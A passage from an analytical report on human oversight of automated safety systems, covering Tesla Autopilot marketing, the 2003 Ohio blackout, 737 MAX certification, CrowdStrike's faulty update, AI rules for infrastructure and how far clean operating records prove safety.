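The random assignment makes this fairly good evidence that the name affects what people believe. But "Autopilot" was already famous, so some respondents may have been reacting to what they had heard about Tesla. Few had driven a car with a Level 2 system, and the survey did not measure how people drive. Digital Trends reports that Tesla disputed the findings and said its own research showed something very different.

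Knowing the product well does not necessarily keep a driver attentive either. Kahn and colleagues describe an email that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after testing Autopilot in 2016. McNeill already knew anything a better name for the system could have told him, but he became so comfortable using it that he missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

Drivers also need to understand what the car is doing. In a second IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with a similar system. Most could not work out from the dashboard what was happening when the car had not yet detected a vehicle ahead because it was out of range. Most of those without training also had trouble telling when automatic steering was inactive. A short introduction to the icons helped many notice this, but they often still could not explain why it was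 inactive.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over its advertising. The DMV's *Accusation In re Tesla Inc. dba Tesla Motors Inc* quotes a Tesla description of a car that drives to the destination, lets its owner out at the entrance and parks itself. The DMV argued that the feature names and descriptions presented the cars as autonomous, which they were not. An administrative judge agreed after a five-day hearing in July 2025. The Daily Dot quotes the judge as finding that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without constant attention.

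The DMV had known about both names since Tesla began using them, in 2014 and 2016, and Tesla said in its defense that it had relied on the department's "implicit approval", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech. The DMV can fairly be criticized for its long delay, but the delay is not evidence of whether the names misled anyone.

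The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty, as California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

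Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV never proved consumers were misled, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that car buyers could not sue as a group because too much depended on what each buyer had seen. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the advertising was false. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360.

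Tesla now sells "Full Self-Driving" as "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China, Electrek (2026) reports, and began using the new name on its European websites in October 2026. When Dutch regulators approved the system in April, they stressed that it was not self-driving and was more restricted than the US version, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Because the European and US versions differ, it will be hard to tell whether the new name changes how people drive.

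California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1398* (2022) describes a bill, which became law that year, requiring carmakers and dealers to give buyers a notice that names each partial-automation feature and clearly describes its functions and limits. A utility could reasonably demand a similar notice from its suppliers. The surveys, however, cannot show that a product name would mislead control-room staff, who receive formal training.

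### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

Operators who know a system well may still not notice when it stops giving them information. This happened at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, on August 14, 2003, according to the April 2004 final report of the joint US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:31 p.m. | A FirstEnergy power plant near Cleveland shuts down |
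| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 2:32 p.m. | A neighboring utility calls about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy's operators have had no alarm |
| 2:41 p.m. | The main server running the alarm software fails |
| 2:54 p.m. | The backup server fails |
| 3:05 p.m. | A major line sags into a tree and disconnects |
| 3:32 p.m. | A second major line does the same |
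| 3:41 p.m. | A third major line does the same |
| 4:05 p.m. | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the failure begins to spread uncontrollably |

Within about eight minutes of the last event, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

The alarm program had become stuck while processing an event. It produced no more alarms and gave no warning that it had failed, while unprocessed data piled up until the server failed. The backup server then took over all its programs, including the stuck one, and failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every few seconds, could take up to 59 seconds to do so.

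FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about the server failures and restarted the main server at 3:08. The alarms still did not work after the restart, but the staff did not check this with the control room. The operators did not know the alarms had stopped, so for more than an hour they took the silence to mean that nothing important had changed. Several calls from outside suggested otherwise, but the operators did not put the reports together in time.

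The task force concluded that the operators could have prevented the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line disconnected. They therefore had an adequate way to intervene but lacked the information that would have led them to use it.

Besides the alarm failure, the task force blamed FirstEnergy for not understanding the weaknesses of its network and not trimming its trees. All three lines touched trees while carrying no more than their rated load, and the first was carrying only 44% of it. The regional coordinators who should have provided a second view of the grid also had problems. At one of them, an analyst corrected an error in the state estimator but forgot to turn its automatic runs back on.

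Neither the MAX disagreement alert nor the Ohio alarms let operators distinguish "no problem" from "no information". One remedy is a separate monitor that regularly checks the alarm system and warns operators if it stops responding. A NERC standard that took effect in 2018 requires grid operators to have one. Such a monitor directly addresses the Ohio failure, provided that it does not run on the same server as the alarms. Displays should also show the age of each reading, so that an old value does not look current.

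### Must a person always be able to override?

The MAX crashes are the obvious argument for giving people the final say. MCAS was acting on false data, the pilots had evidence that something was wrong, and the aircraft could fly safely without MCAS. But Boeing's override was too broad. The cutout switches stopped MCAS by disconnecting the trim motor, which also disabled the thumb switches pilots used to adjust trim.

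On the older 737 NG, one of the two cutout switches disconnected only the automatic trim, so a pilot could use it and still trim electrically. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both. Keeping the NG arrangement would have helped only if Boeing had also changed the procedure, which told pilots to use both switches. The MAX case supports designing overrides that stop one function and leave the operator with enough power to undo what that function has already done.

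The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, supports the opposing argument. After the reactor shut down, a relief valve opened and stuck, letting cooling water escape. The operators believed the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the water. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. That level was rising, partly because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. Their training taught them not to let the tank fill completely, so within a few minutes they shut off one pump and cut back the flow from the other. About half of the core eventually melted, although little radiation escaped.

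A presidential commission concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But people also had to stop the leak by closing a backup valve, which they did more than two hours after it began. They could not have done this if all manual control had been removed.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limited when operators could override emergency systems. In April 1979 it told owners of similar plants to keep emergency pumps running unless this would make the plant unsafe, and specified conditions for stopping them. One set of conditions required the pumps to have run for 20 minutes and the cooling water to be at least 50°F below its boiling point. The accident supports letting operators stop a protective action, but only after independent measurements show that the plant no longer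 needs it.

Protective relays can disconnect a faulty line in about a tenth of a second, too fast for a person to intervene. Waiting for approval would let the fault damage equipment or destabilize the grid. Engineers can control a relay beforehand by choosing and testing its settings, and operators can restore the line afterward.

The Sammis–Star line shows why relay settings matter. In 2003, its relay measured a low voltage and a very high current, which can indicate a distant short circuit. There was no short circuit, but the relay disconnected the line as its settings required. An operator veto would not have solved this problem. NERC instead had utilities review similar relays so that they would be less likely to disconnect lines during an overload.

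Since the A320 entered service in 1988, the flight computers on most Airbus models have normally prevented pilots from stalling the aircraft or banking it too steeply, however hard they move the controls. But on the Boeing 777, a pilot can exceed similar limits by using more force. The Airbus limits helped in the 2009 Hudson River ditching, where the NTSB found that they let the captain pull the control stick all the way back without risking a stall.

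These protections can also act on bad data. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions after it left Bilbao, Spain. The computers relied on the two that agreed, rejected the correct one, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent. He had to keep pulling back on the stick until the crew, after consulting the airline's engineers, removed the protection by switching off one of the air data units. They landed safely in Munich.

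The Airbus cases support firm limits on what an operator can do in a hurry, and a deliberate way to turn those limits off when they rely on wrong inputs. The Lufthansa crew was at about 31,000 feet and had time to look for a way to do this. The crews of the two MAX flights that crashed would have needed a much quicker method. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both companies' approaches carry risk, and that a manufacturer should explain any departure from its usual approach to people who know the older product. Boeing gave no such explanation when it disabled the control column's ability to interrupt nose-down trim.

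### What CISA asks of infrastructure owners

For AI that directly influences control, 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends points at which a person can intervene, rather than human approval of every automated action. Safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state would trigger these points. Owners should also decide in advance how poorly the AI can perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

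Much of the guidance concerns whether operators know that AI is present. Some industrial equipment now has AI built in, so an owner could install it without realizing. CISA advises owners to use contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features and let the operator decide when to disable them. Suppliers should also tell customers if they find signs that their AI can give bad advice or act wrongly. A similar duty would have covered Boeing's disagreement alert in 2017.

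The guidance recommends putting the AI's performance on operators' existing displays and recording its inputs and outputs under its own identity, to show what it is doing. Staff should learn to check the AI's conclusions against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can see and hear at the equipment. The guidance also encourages tools that explain an AI's decisions, but describes it as an open question whether they are good enough for industrial control.

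Owners should include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their existing safety and emergency procedures. This advice fits the evidence from the MAX and Ohio, but it is voluntary and leaves owners to decide how quickly a bypass must work. An owner can find out how quickly it must work by having a normal shift crew use it in a simulator while the AI gives wrong instructions. The exercise should continue until the crew has stabilized the plant, because the Ethiopian pilots switched MCAS off and their plane still crashed.

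### Who gets the blame

An override can also make operators look more responsible than they were. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. She argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

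Three Mile Island is one of her main cases. Many people blamed the operators for cutting back the cooling, but the plant's designers had given them a misleading valve light and no direct measurement of how much water covered the core. Another is Air France 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

The argument also fits much of the aftermath of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber had set up the car to rely on the safety driver for emergency braking. The NTSB criticized the company's safety management as well as the driver, who had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

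Operators do not always take all the blame. Ethiopia's final report named only MCAS as the probable cause of its crash, and the jury in the Benavides case assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. But Elish's argument does not make every operator blameless. The Tempe driver could have watched the road, and the Key Largo driver was pressing the accelerator.

Her argument is most useful for checking a design before an accident. If a utility's safety case relies on an operator to stop a faulty action, the utility should be able to show what the operator would see, how much time they would have and which control would work. CISA writes that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but those humans include the engineers who choose the alarms and the managers who set staffing levels.

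## Who approves the system and its later changes

If a utility claims that its operators can stop a faulty automated action in time, somebody has to check that claim, and check it again whenever the software changes. Industries differ in who checks, how independent the checkers are, and whether they check before the system goes into use.

### Approval before use or recall afterward

The table compares the US arrangements.

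| Industry | Government approval before use | Who checks the claims | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Yes, from the FAA | FAA staff, and the manufacturer's own employees acting for the FAA | The FAA approves an amended design |
| Cars | No | The manufacturer; NHTSA tests some models and investigates defects | The manufacturer decides |
| Nuclear plants | Yes, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Commission staff, including inspectors based at each plant | The owner decides, unless the change fails one of eight tests |
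| Refineries and chemical plants | No general federal approval | The owner; federal or state inspectors visit some sites | The owner reviews them in writing |
| Power grid control software | No | The owner; regional auditors check compliance with NERC standards | The owner tests and authorizes them |

A US carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards and can then sell them without NHTSA's approval. No federal standard covers how well a Level 2 system must detect a crossing truck or monitor its driver, so Tesla didn't have to certify either capability. The main outside check on Autopilot was the defect investigation that led to the 2023 recall. European countries require approval before sale, so Dutch regulators examined FSD before Tesla could offer it there.

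Relying on recalls means waiting for failures. Regulators can learn from car crashes one at a time, but a single grid failure can black out a region, so grids need more checking in advance.

Nuclear regulation deals most explicitly with later changes. An owner can alter a plant without permission only if the answer to each of eight questions is no. One question is whether the change could cause a malfunction with a different result from any already analyzed. If Boeing had faced that question in 2016, it would have had to compare a false MCAS command of 2.5 degrees at low speed with the 0.6-degree command in the original design. But the plant's owner answers the questions, and inspectors review only some of the answers, so an owner who relies on a wrong assumption could still alter the plant without permission.

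US refineries and chemical plants must review changes to their technology and equipment in writing, except when they replace something with an equivalent. A new version of the same software can look like an equivalent even if it behaves differently. Owners also assess the hazards of their own processes. For shutdown systems, IEC 61511 adds some independence by requiring an assessment team that includes a senior person from outside the design team. Britain goes further by requiring operators of its most hazardous sites to send the regulator a safety report.

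On the US grid, NERC's rules for changing control-center software are mainly about security. The most important control centers must test a change away from the live system and confirm that their security protections still work. A new forecasting model could pass that test and still produce bad forecasts during an ice storm.

### How the MCAS change escaped a full review

The FAA first approved the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth design derived from it. Under the FAA's changed product rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft generally has to meet current requirements only for the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. Even for those parts, it can use an older requirement if, for example, meeting the new one would be impractical or add little safety. The MAX therefore had to meet requirements from various years between 1967 and 2012, when Boeing applied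 for approval, and Boeing chose to meet a few later ones.

The rule exists for good reason, since parts with decades of service have a known record and making manufacturers requalify all of them would discourage improvements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that it worked for changes considered separately. The rule was much less effective at showing how several changes might combine or affect the crew.

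MCAS changed during the approval process, which ran from Boeing's application in June 2012 to approval in March 2017. Boeing designed the software for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds in 2016. The review panel found that Boeing had not updated all of the certification documents to reflect the changes. Nobody properly rechecked the design assumptions or evaluated the possible effects in the cockpit, and the safety assessments were only partly revised. Some of the data and assumptions came from an earlier aircraft configuration.

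Boeing never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, and the relevant information was spread over many documents, so an FAA engineer would have had trouble seeing the problem. The panel recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, including the people who fly and maintain it.

A utility could easily make the same kind of change. An owner might approve software that adjusts a pump by up to 2%, then raise the limit to 10% after a good first year. The code could be almost identical, but the original analysis of what happens after a false reading would no longer apply. Owners should repeat that analysis whenever they give software more authority or use it in new conditions, even if the code change is small.

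### Delegated certification

US law lets the FAA authorize a manufacturer's employees to review designs and make findings on the agency's behalf. A dedicated FAA office supervised the Boeing unit these employees belonged to. The office also reserved some findings for itself, so it had to do its own certification work while overseeing Boeing's.

The case for delegation is strong. Most aviation authorities use it, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review said it gives them access to a pool of expertise. A regulator would struggle to employ enough specialists in every part of an airliner, especially since the people who know a new system best usually work for the company designing it. The panel concluded that even extensive delegation does not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays closely involved.

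The FAA did not stay closely involved with MCAS. Its office at Boeing was understaffed, and some of its engineers had little experience with important parts of the MAX. The FAA also had very few human factors specialists to work on certification. It knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

Boeing's own reviewers were also under pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported on a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they perceived potential undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The international panel separately heard of undue pressure on Boeing's reviewers, which makes the survey finding more credible. The committee also accused Boeing of a culture of concealment, citing examples that included the slow simulator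 test and the disagreement alert that did not work.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The international panel said more cautiously that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". As systems become more complex, they can interact in ways the rule writers did not foresee. Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence that a utility's new automation is safe, particularly if the standards are older than the technology.

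### The criminal case against Boeing

Federal prosecutors brought a narrower charge against Boeing, over what it had told the FAA group that set training requirements for MAX pilots. According to the Department of Justice, two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived this group about MCAS. The charge quotes an email of January 17, 2017, in which a Boeing employee asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report because it was "way outside the normal operating envelope". By then, Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds.

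In January 2021, Boeing admitted responsibility and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government would drop the charge if the company kept its promises. A jury acquitted one of the technical pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in March 2022. In May 2024, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

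The government dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025 and signed a non-prosecution agreement instead. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the victims' families, and safety and quality measures (Fortune, 2025). The government also dropped its plan for an independent monitor to oversee Boeing for three years and had the company hire a compliance consultant, according to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case*.

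O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. FlightGlobal reports that he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no power to overrule the prosecutors. Some of the families appealed. On March 31, the Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the government had not violated their rights, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the decision to dismiss. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

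Boeing never stood trial, and the appeal was about the families' rights, so the outcome provides little evidence of how well the approval process worked. The appeals court remarked, as background to its ruling, that the pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS had caused the crashes. The accident investigations give a much fuller account.

### What has changed since 2020

Under the certification law that Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it at large aircraft manufacturers, and it can fine managers who interfere with their work. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behavior behind a critical new design feature before it delegates findings on that feature. These measures address the problems that investigators found with MCAS, but they still require the FAA to have enough qualified staff.

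Other parts of the reform have been slower. The law barred the FAA from approving airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were not ready in time, so Congress exempted them in return for the upgrades now due across the fleet. Manufacturers must also adopt safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and reducing risks. Existing manufacturers have until 2027 to fully implement them. The FAA had aimed to update its changed product rule in 2025, but it is unclear whether it has finished.

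The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety came after the MAX crashes but was not a response to them. An advisory group had finished recommending consistent safety criteria in 2010, and Europe adopted them in January 2020. The rule limits the risk of a catastrophe from two failures when one could remain hidden for more than a single flight, and it makes certain inspections for hidden failures mandatory. It also requires manufacturers to assess how a system failure could affect the aircraft's structure. These changes are useful, but the false sensor readings in the MAX crashes were not hidden failures of this type, since they caused trouble almost immediately.

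The guidance published with the rule is more relevant to MCAS. It responds to a 2014 NTSB recommendation that the FAA ensure manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions about new technology. The NTSB made that recommendation four years before Lion Air 610 crashed, and the guidance came out six years after the crash.

### Leveson's analysis of the whole control system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents happen because a system is controlled badly, even when none of its parts fails. *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* describes a related problem with MCAS. The software correctly carried out its requirements, but those requirements led to full nose-down trim after a sensor failure. Checking the code against the requirements would not have revealed this flaw.

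In Leveson's hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, with the commands each gives and the feedback it receives. Finally, they look for ways each command could be unsafe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) divides these into four types, and the table shows how they might apply to MCAS's command to trim the nose down.

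| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | The column stays too light as the aircraft nears a stall |
| The controller gives it when it is harmful | MCAS pushes the nose down in a normal climb because of a false reading |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | MCAS acts again before the pilots have fully corrected its last command |
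| It lasts too long or stops too soon | MCAS moves the stabilizer farther than the pilots can counter |

Finally, the engineers work out how each case could arise and what would prevent it. They do not need a probability for every step. This helps with software and human decisions, because probabilities for these are often guesses.

Rodrigo Lopes Rose, one of Leveson's students, studied both crashes in a 2024 MIT thesis, *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*. He first used Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, a related method for analyzing past accidents. He found that the industry's standards did too little to account for human behavior in safety assessments or to uncover hidden assumptions. They were also weak on accidents in which no component fails, and on feedback between events, such as MCAS and a pilot repeatedly undoing each other's trim.

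Rose (2024) gives an example of a hidden assumption in his presentation of the work. Boeing had written down that pilots would recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer, but not the underlying assumption that a false MCAS activation would always produce continuous trim. MCAS actually stopped and started. Engineers usually list the assumptions they doubt, so a list may leave out the ones that everybody takes for granted.

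Rose also questions whether a fault and the flight conditions that make it dangerous are independent. As described earlier, Boeing multiplied the two probabilities for one of its hazard ratings, which allowed a fault that occurred once in 10,000 hours to meet a limit of once in 10 million hours. But MCAS could itself push the aircraft into those conditions. If, for illustration, it did so in half of all faults, the two would occur together once in 20,000 hours, or 500 times the limit. A utility would make the same error if it treated a controller fault and an overloaded line as independent when the fault could cause the overload.

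Rose then used STPA on the same aircraft systems and found that it helped with all four weaknesses. This is limited evidence, because he already knew how the aircraft had crashed and so had reason to look closely at the sensor, the trim motor and the checklist. An engineer in 2015 would have had thousands of other possibilities to consider.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a fairer test, in which about 20 experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies applied STPA to real systems without knowing which flaws had appeared in service. The systems had already been through standard assessments. The organizers then compared the experts' results with the known flaws. The experts found real flaws that earlier teams had missed, and most thought STPA would have caught the MAX problems more reliably than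 current methods.

The blind comparison is much better evidence than the opinions about the MAX, which came from people who had just discussed its flaws. But the project did not cover a full certification, and John Thomas coauthored the STPA handbook. It would also help to know how many harmless issues the method raised, and whether the earlier teams would have found the flaws with more time. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a good analysis usually needs a facilitator with years of experience.

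Some evidence from outside aviation is encouraging. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a trial of the method at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. According to the trial's report, an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although that too is a judgment in hindsight. Utilities already have diagrams of many of their control loops, so they could try the method on one new system at modest cost. The results so far support adding it to existing checks, but not replacing them with it.

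Regulators may have trouble learning what such an analysis finds. The experts in the FAA project warned that a company has little reason to share new concerns if doing so would only delay its approval. A utility's software supplier could have the same incentive to withhold them, so the utility should require the full analysis in its contract before it chooses a product.

### The CrowdStrike update

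On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals and some emergency call centers lost access to computer systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not restart normally, and staff had to repair them by hand.

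CrowdStrike explained the fault in a report that August. The update contained new instructions that the software on each computer read to detect attacks. One type of instruction had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no trouble at first because earlier instructions accepted anything in the last field. The July update was the first to check that field, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker was also wrongly designed for 21 values, so it passed the update.

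CrowdStrike treated these instructions as data and did not release them in stages, although it released new versions of its main software that way. Customers who had chosen to stay one version behind still received the instructions immediately. CrowdStrike took less care with data than with software, even though a mistake in either could crash the computer. Similarly, after the 2016 change, MCAS could do far more harm than the original version but did not get a full new assessment.

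CrowdStrike said it would add tests, release such updates in stages and give customers more control over them. If it had first sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines and waited for the results, it could have limited the damage to about 85,000 computers. Staged release works well against faults that appear right away, but it would probably not have exposed the flaw in MCAS, because the MAX flew for 17 months before its first crash. To find that sort of flaw, testers have to deliberately give the system bad inputs.

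The case shows infrastructure owners that a supplier can change a control-room computer without their review. The simplest remedy is to block automatic updates on control systems and test each update on a spare machine first. But a security update may fix a weakness that attackers are already using, so a long delay is also risky. An owner can limit both risks by updating one of two redundant computers, watching it for a set period, and then updating the other.

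### Rules for AI in infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has the broadest legal requirements so far. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the maker intends it as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker must manage the system's risks, keep records, meet standards for accuracy and robustness, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of.

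These duties were to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, European owners can ask for the same evidence in their contracts, but the Act does not require suppliers to provide it.

Even when the duties apply, the makers of most high-risk infrastructure systems will assess their own compliance, which is closer to how the United States regulates cars than to how it regulates airliners. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which could catch a change like the one to MCAS. But changes that the maker planned and described in its first assessment do not count as substantial, so if that plan was too broad, a system that keeps learning could change its behavior considerably without another review.

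The United States has no comparable federal law for AI in infrastructure. CISA's guidance is voluntary, though nuclear plants still need approval for some changes.

It can be difficult for a regulator to be independent when it is also the user. The FAA, for example, both regulates aviation and runs the US air traffic system, where it is introducing an AI tool called SMART to help manage traffic. On October 13, 2026, 23 Democratic members of the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*, reports that the members worried it might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

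The letter raises possible problems but is not evidence that SMART has caused any. Whether SMART could invent information depends on how it works. A model that only forecasts traffic would be more likely to give a wrong number than a made-up fact. The request for an outside review is still reasonable, because the separate FAA office that oversees the safety of air traffic services answers to the same administrator as the people introducing the tool. The Government Accountability Office is independent of the FAA, but it can only make recommendations and cannot stop the rollout. Its review would be most useful if it established what controllers are supposed to do when SMART is wrong, and who must approve the change if the FAA later gives SMART more authority.

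## What operating experience can prove

Suppliers and regulators often cite a system's record in service as evidence that it is safe. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash. A record without crashes is good evidence that a system has no common failures, but weak evidence that it has no rare ones.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system has the same chance of failing, p, each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance of such luck, so they solve

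(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. After 1,000 uses with no failures, an owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone cannot show that.

| Claim | Failure-free use needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| A type of shutdown valve fails in fewer than 1 in 100 tests | 300 tests | 3 years for 50 valves, with two tests each a year |
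| A car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles | 300 million miles | 11 days for a million cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year |
| A plant fails less than once in 10,000 years | 30,000 plant-years | 300 years for 100 identical plants |
| An aircraft system causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion flight hours | 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |

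US drivers have slightly more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so the figure for cars is close to the human standard. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover enough miles to be tested against that standard. Tesla's customers cover that distance much faster. But a fleet that large will have some fatal crashes, so the test is whether it has fewer than comparable drivers would.

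Each failure increases the operating experience needed to support the same claim. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. A group of plants that had already had one accident would therefore need about 47,000 plant-years.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. The 737 had been in service for decades before the MAX, but none of that experience covered MCAS. A major software update can likewise mean that earlier operating hours no longer count.

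Plant owners avoid the 30,000-year wait by testing parts separately. Suppose a dangerous upset happens once in 10 years, the shutdown system fails in 1 upset out of 100, and a backup relief valve fails in 1 out of 10. An accident requires all three together, which should happen once in 10,000 years. The owner can support the two failure rates with 300 failure-free tests of the shutdown system and 30 of the valve.

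This works only if the safeguards fail independently. If 5% of the shutdown system's failures also disabled the valve, the accident would be likely about once in 6,900 years. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this connection, so the owner also has to look for it in the design.

The redesigned MCAS has the same problem. Ten million flight hours without an MCAS crash would show only that such crashes happen fewer than 3 times per 10 million hours, a bound 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

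### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla has published crash rates for Autopilot since 2018. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it. It gave the US average as one per 702,000 miles. If these figures are taken at face value, driving with Autopilot was about nine times safer than the US average.

But the two figures cover different kinds of crashes. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint, such as a seat belt tensioner, deployed. The national figure includes all crashes reported to police, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of those. Counting only that 18% would make the national average one crash per 3.9 million miles and reduce Autopilot's advantage from nine times to 1.6 times.

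That correction is too large, because belt tensioners can fire when airbags do not. It would also make Teslas without Autopilot look four times worse than the average car, which is hard to believe. The two sets of crashes are too different to compare this way.

Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids that problem, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. This can greatly skew the comparison. In the following invented example, freeways have one crash per 3 million miles, other roads have one per 750,000 miles, and Autopilot doesn't change either rate.

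| | Miles on freeways | Miles on other roads | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on | 90% | 10% | 2.3 million miles |
| Autopilot off | 30% | 70% | 970,000 miles |

Autopilot appears more than twice as safe, although it prevents nothing.

Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, tried to correct Tesla's crash figures for road type and driver age in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023). In Tesla's early reports, cars using Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas using only active safety features. After Goodall allowed for freeway driving, the difference fell to 10%. He also estimated that adjusting for driver age would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%, because its owners included fewer young drivers, who crash most often.

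Goodall had to estimate how much of the driving took place on freeways, so the 10% figure is uncertain. His analysis mainly shows that road type could explain most of the advantage. Vehicle age matters too, since the average car on US roads is more than 12 years old and many cars lack automatic emergency braking. Drivers also choose when to use Autopilot, and they may switch it off in heavy rain or a confusing work zone.

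Tesla could settle much of this by publishing crashes and mileage by road type, weather and software version. It could also send a stricter attention check to a random half of its cars. The two groups would otherwise be similar, so a difference in crashes would be good evidence of the check's effect.

### What insurers and other researchers found

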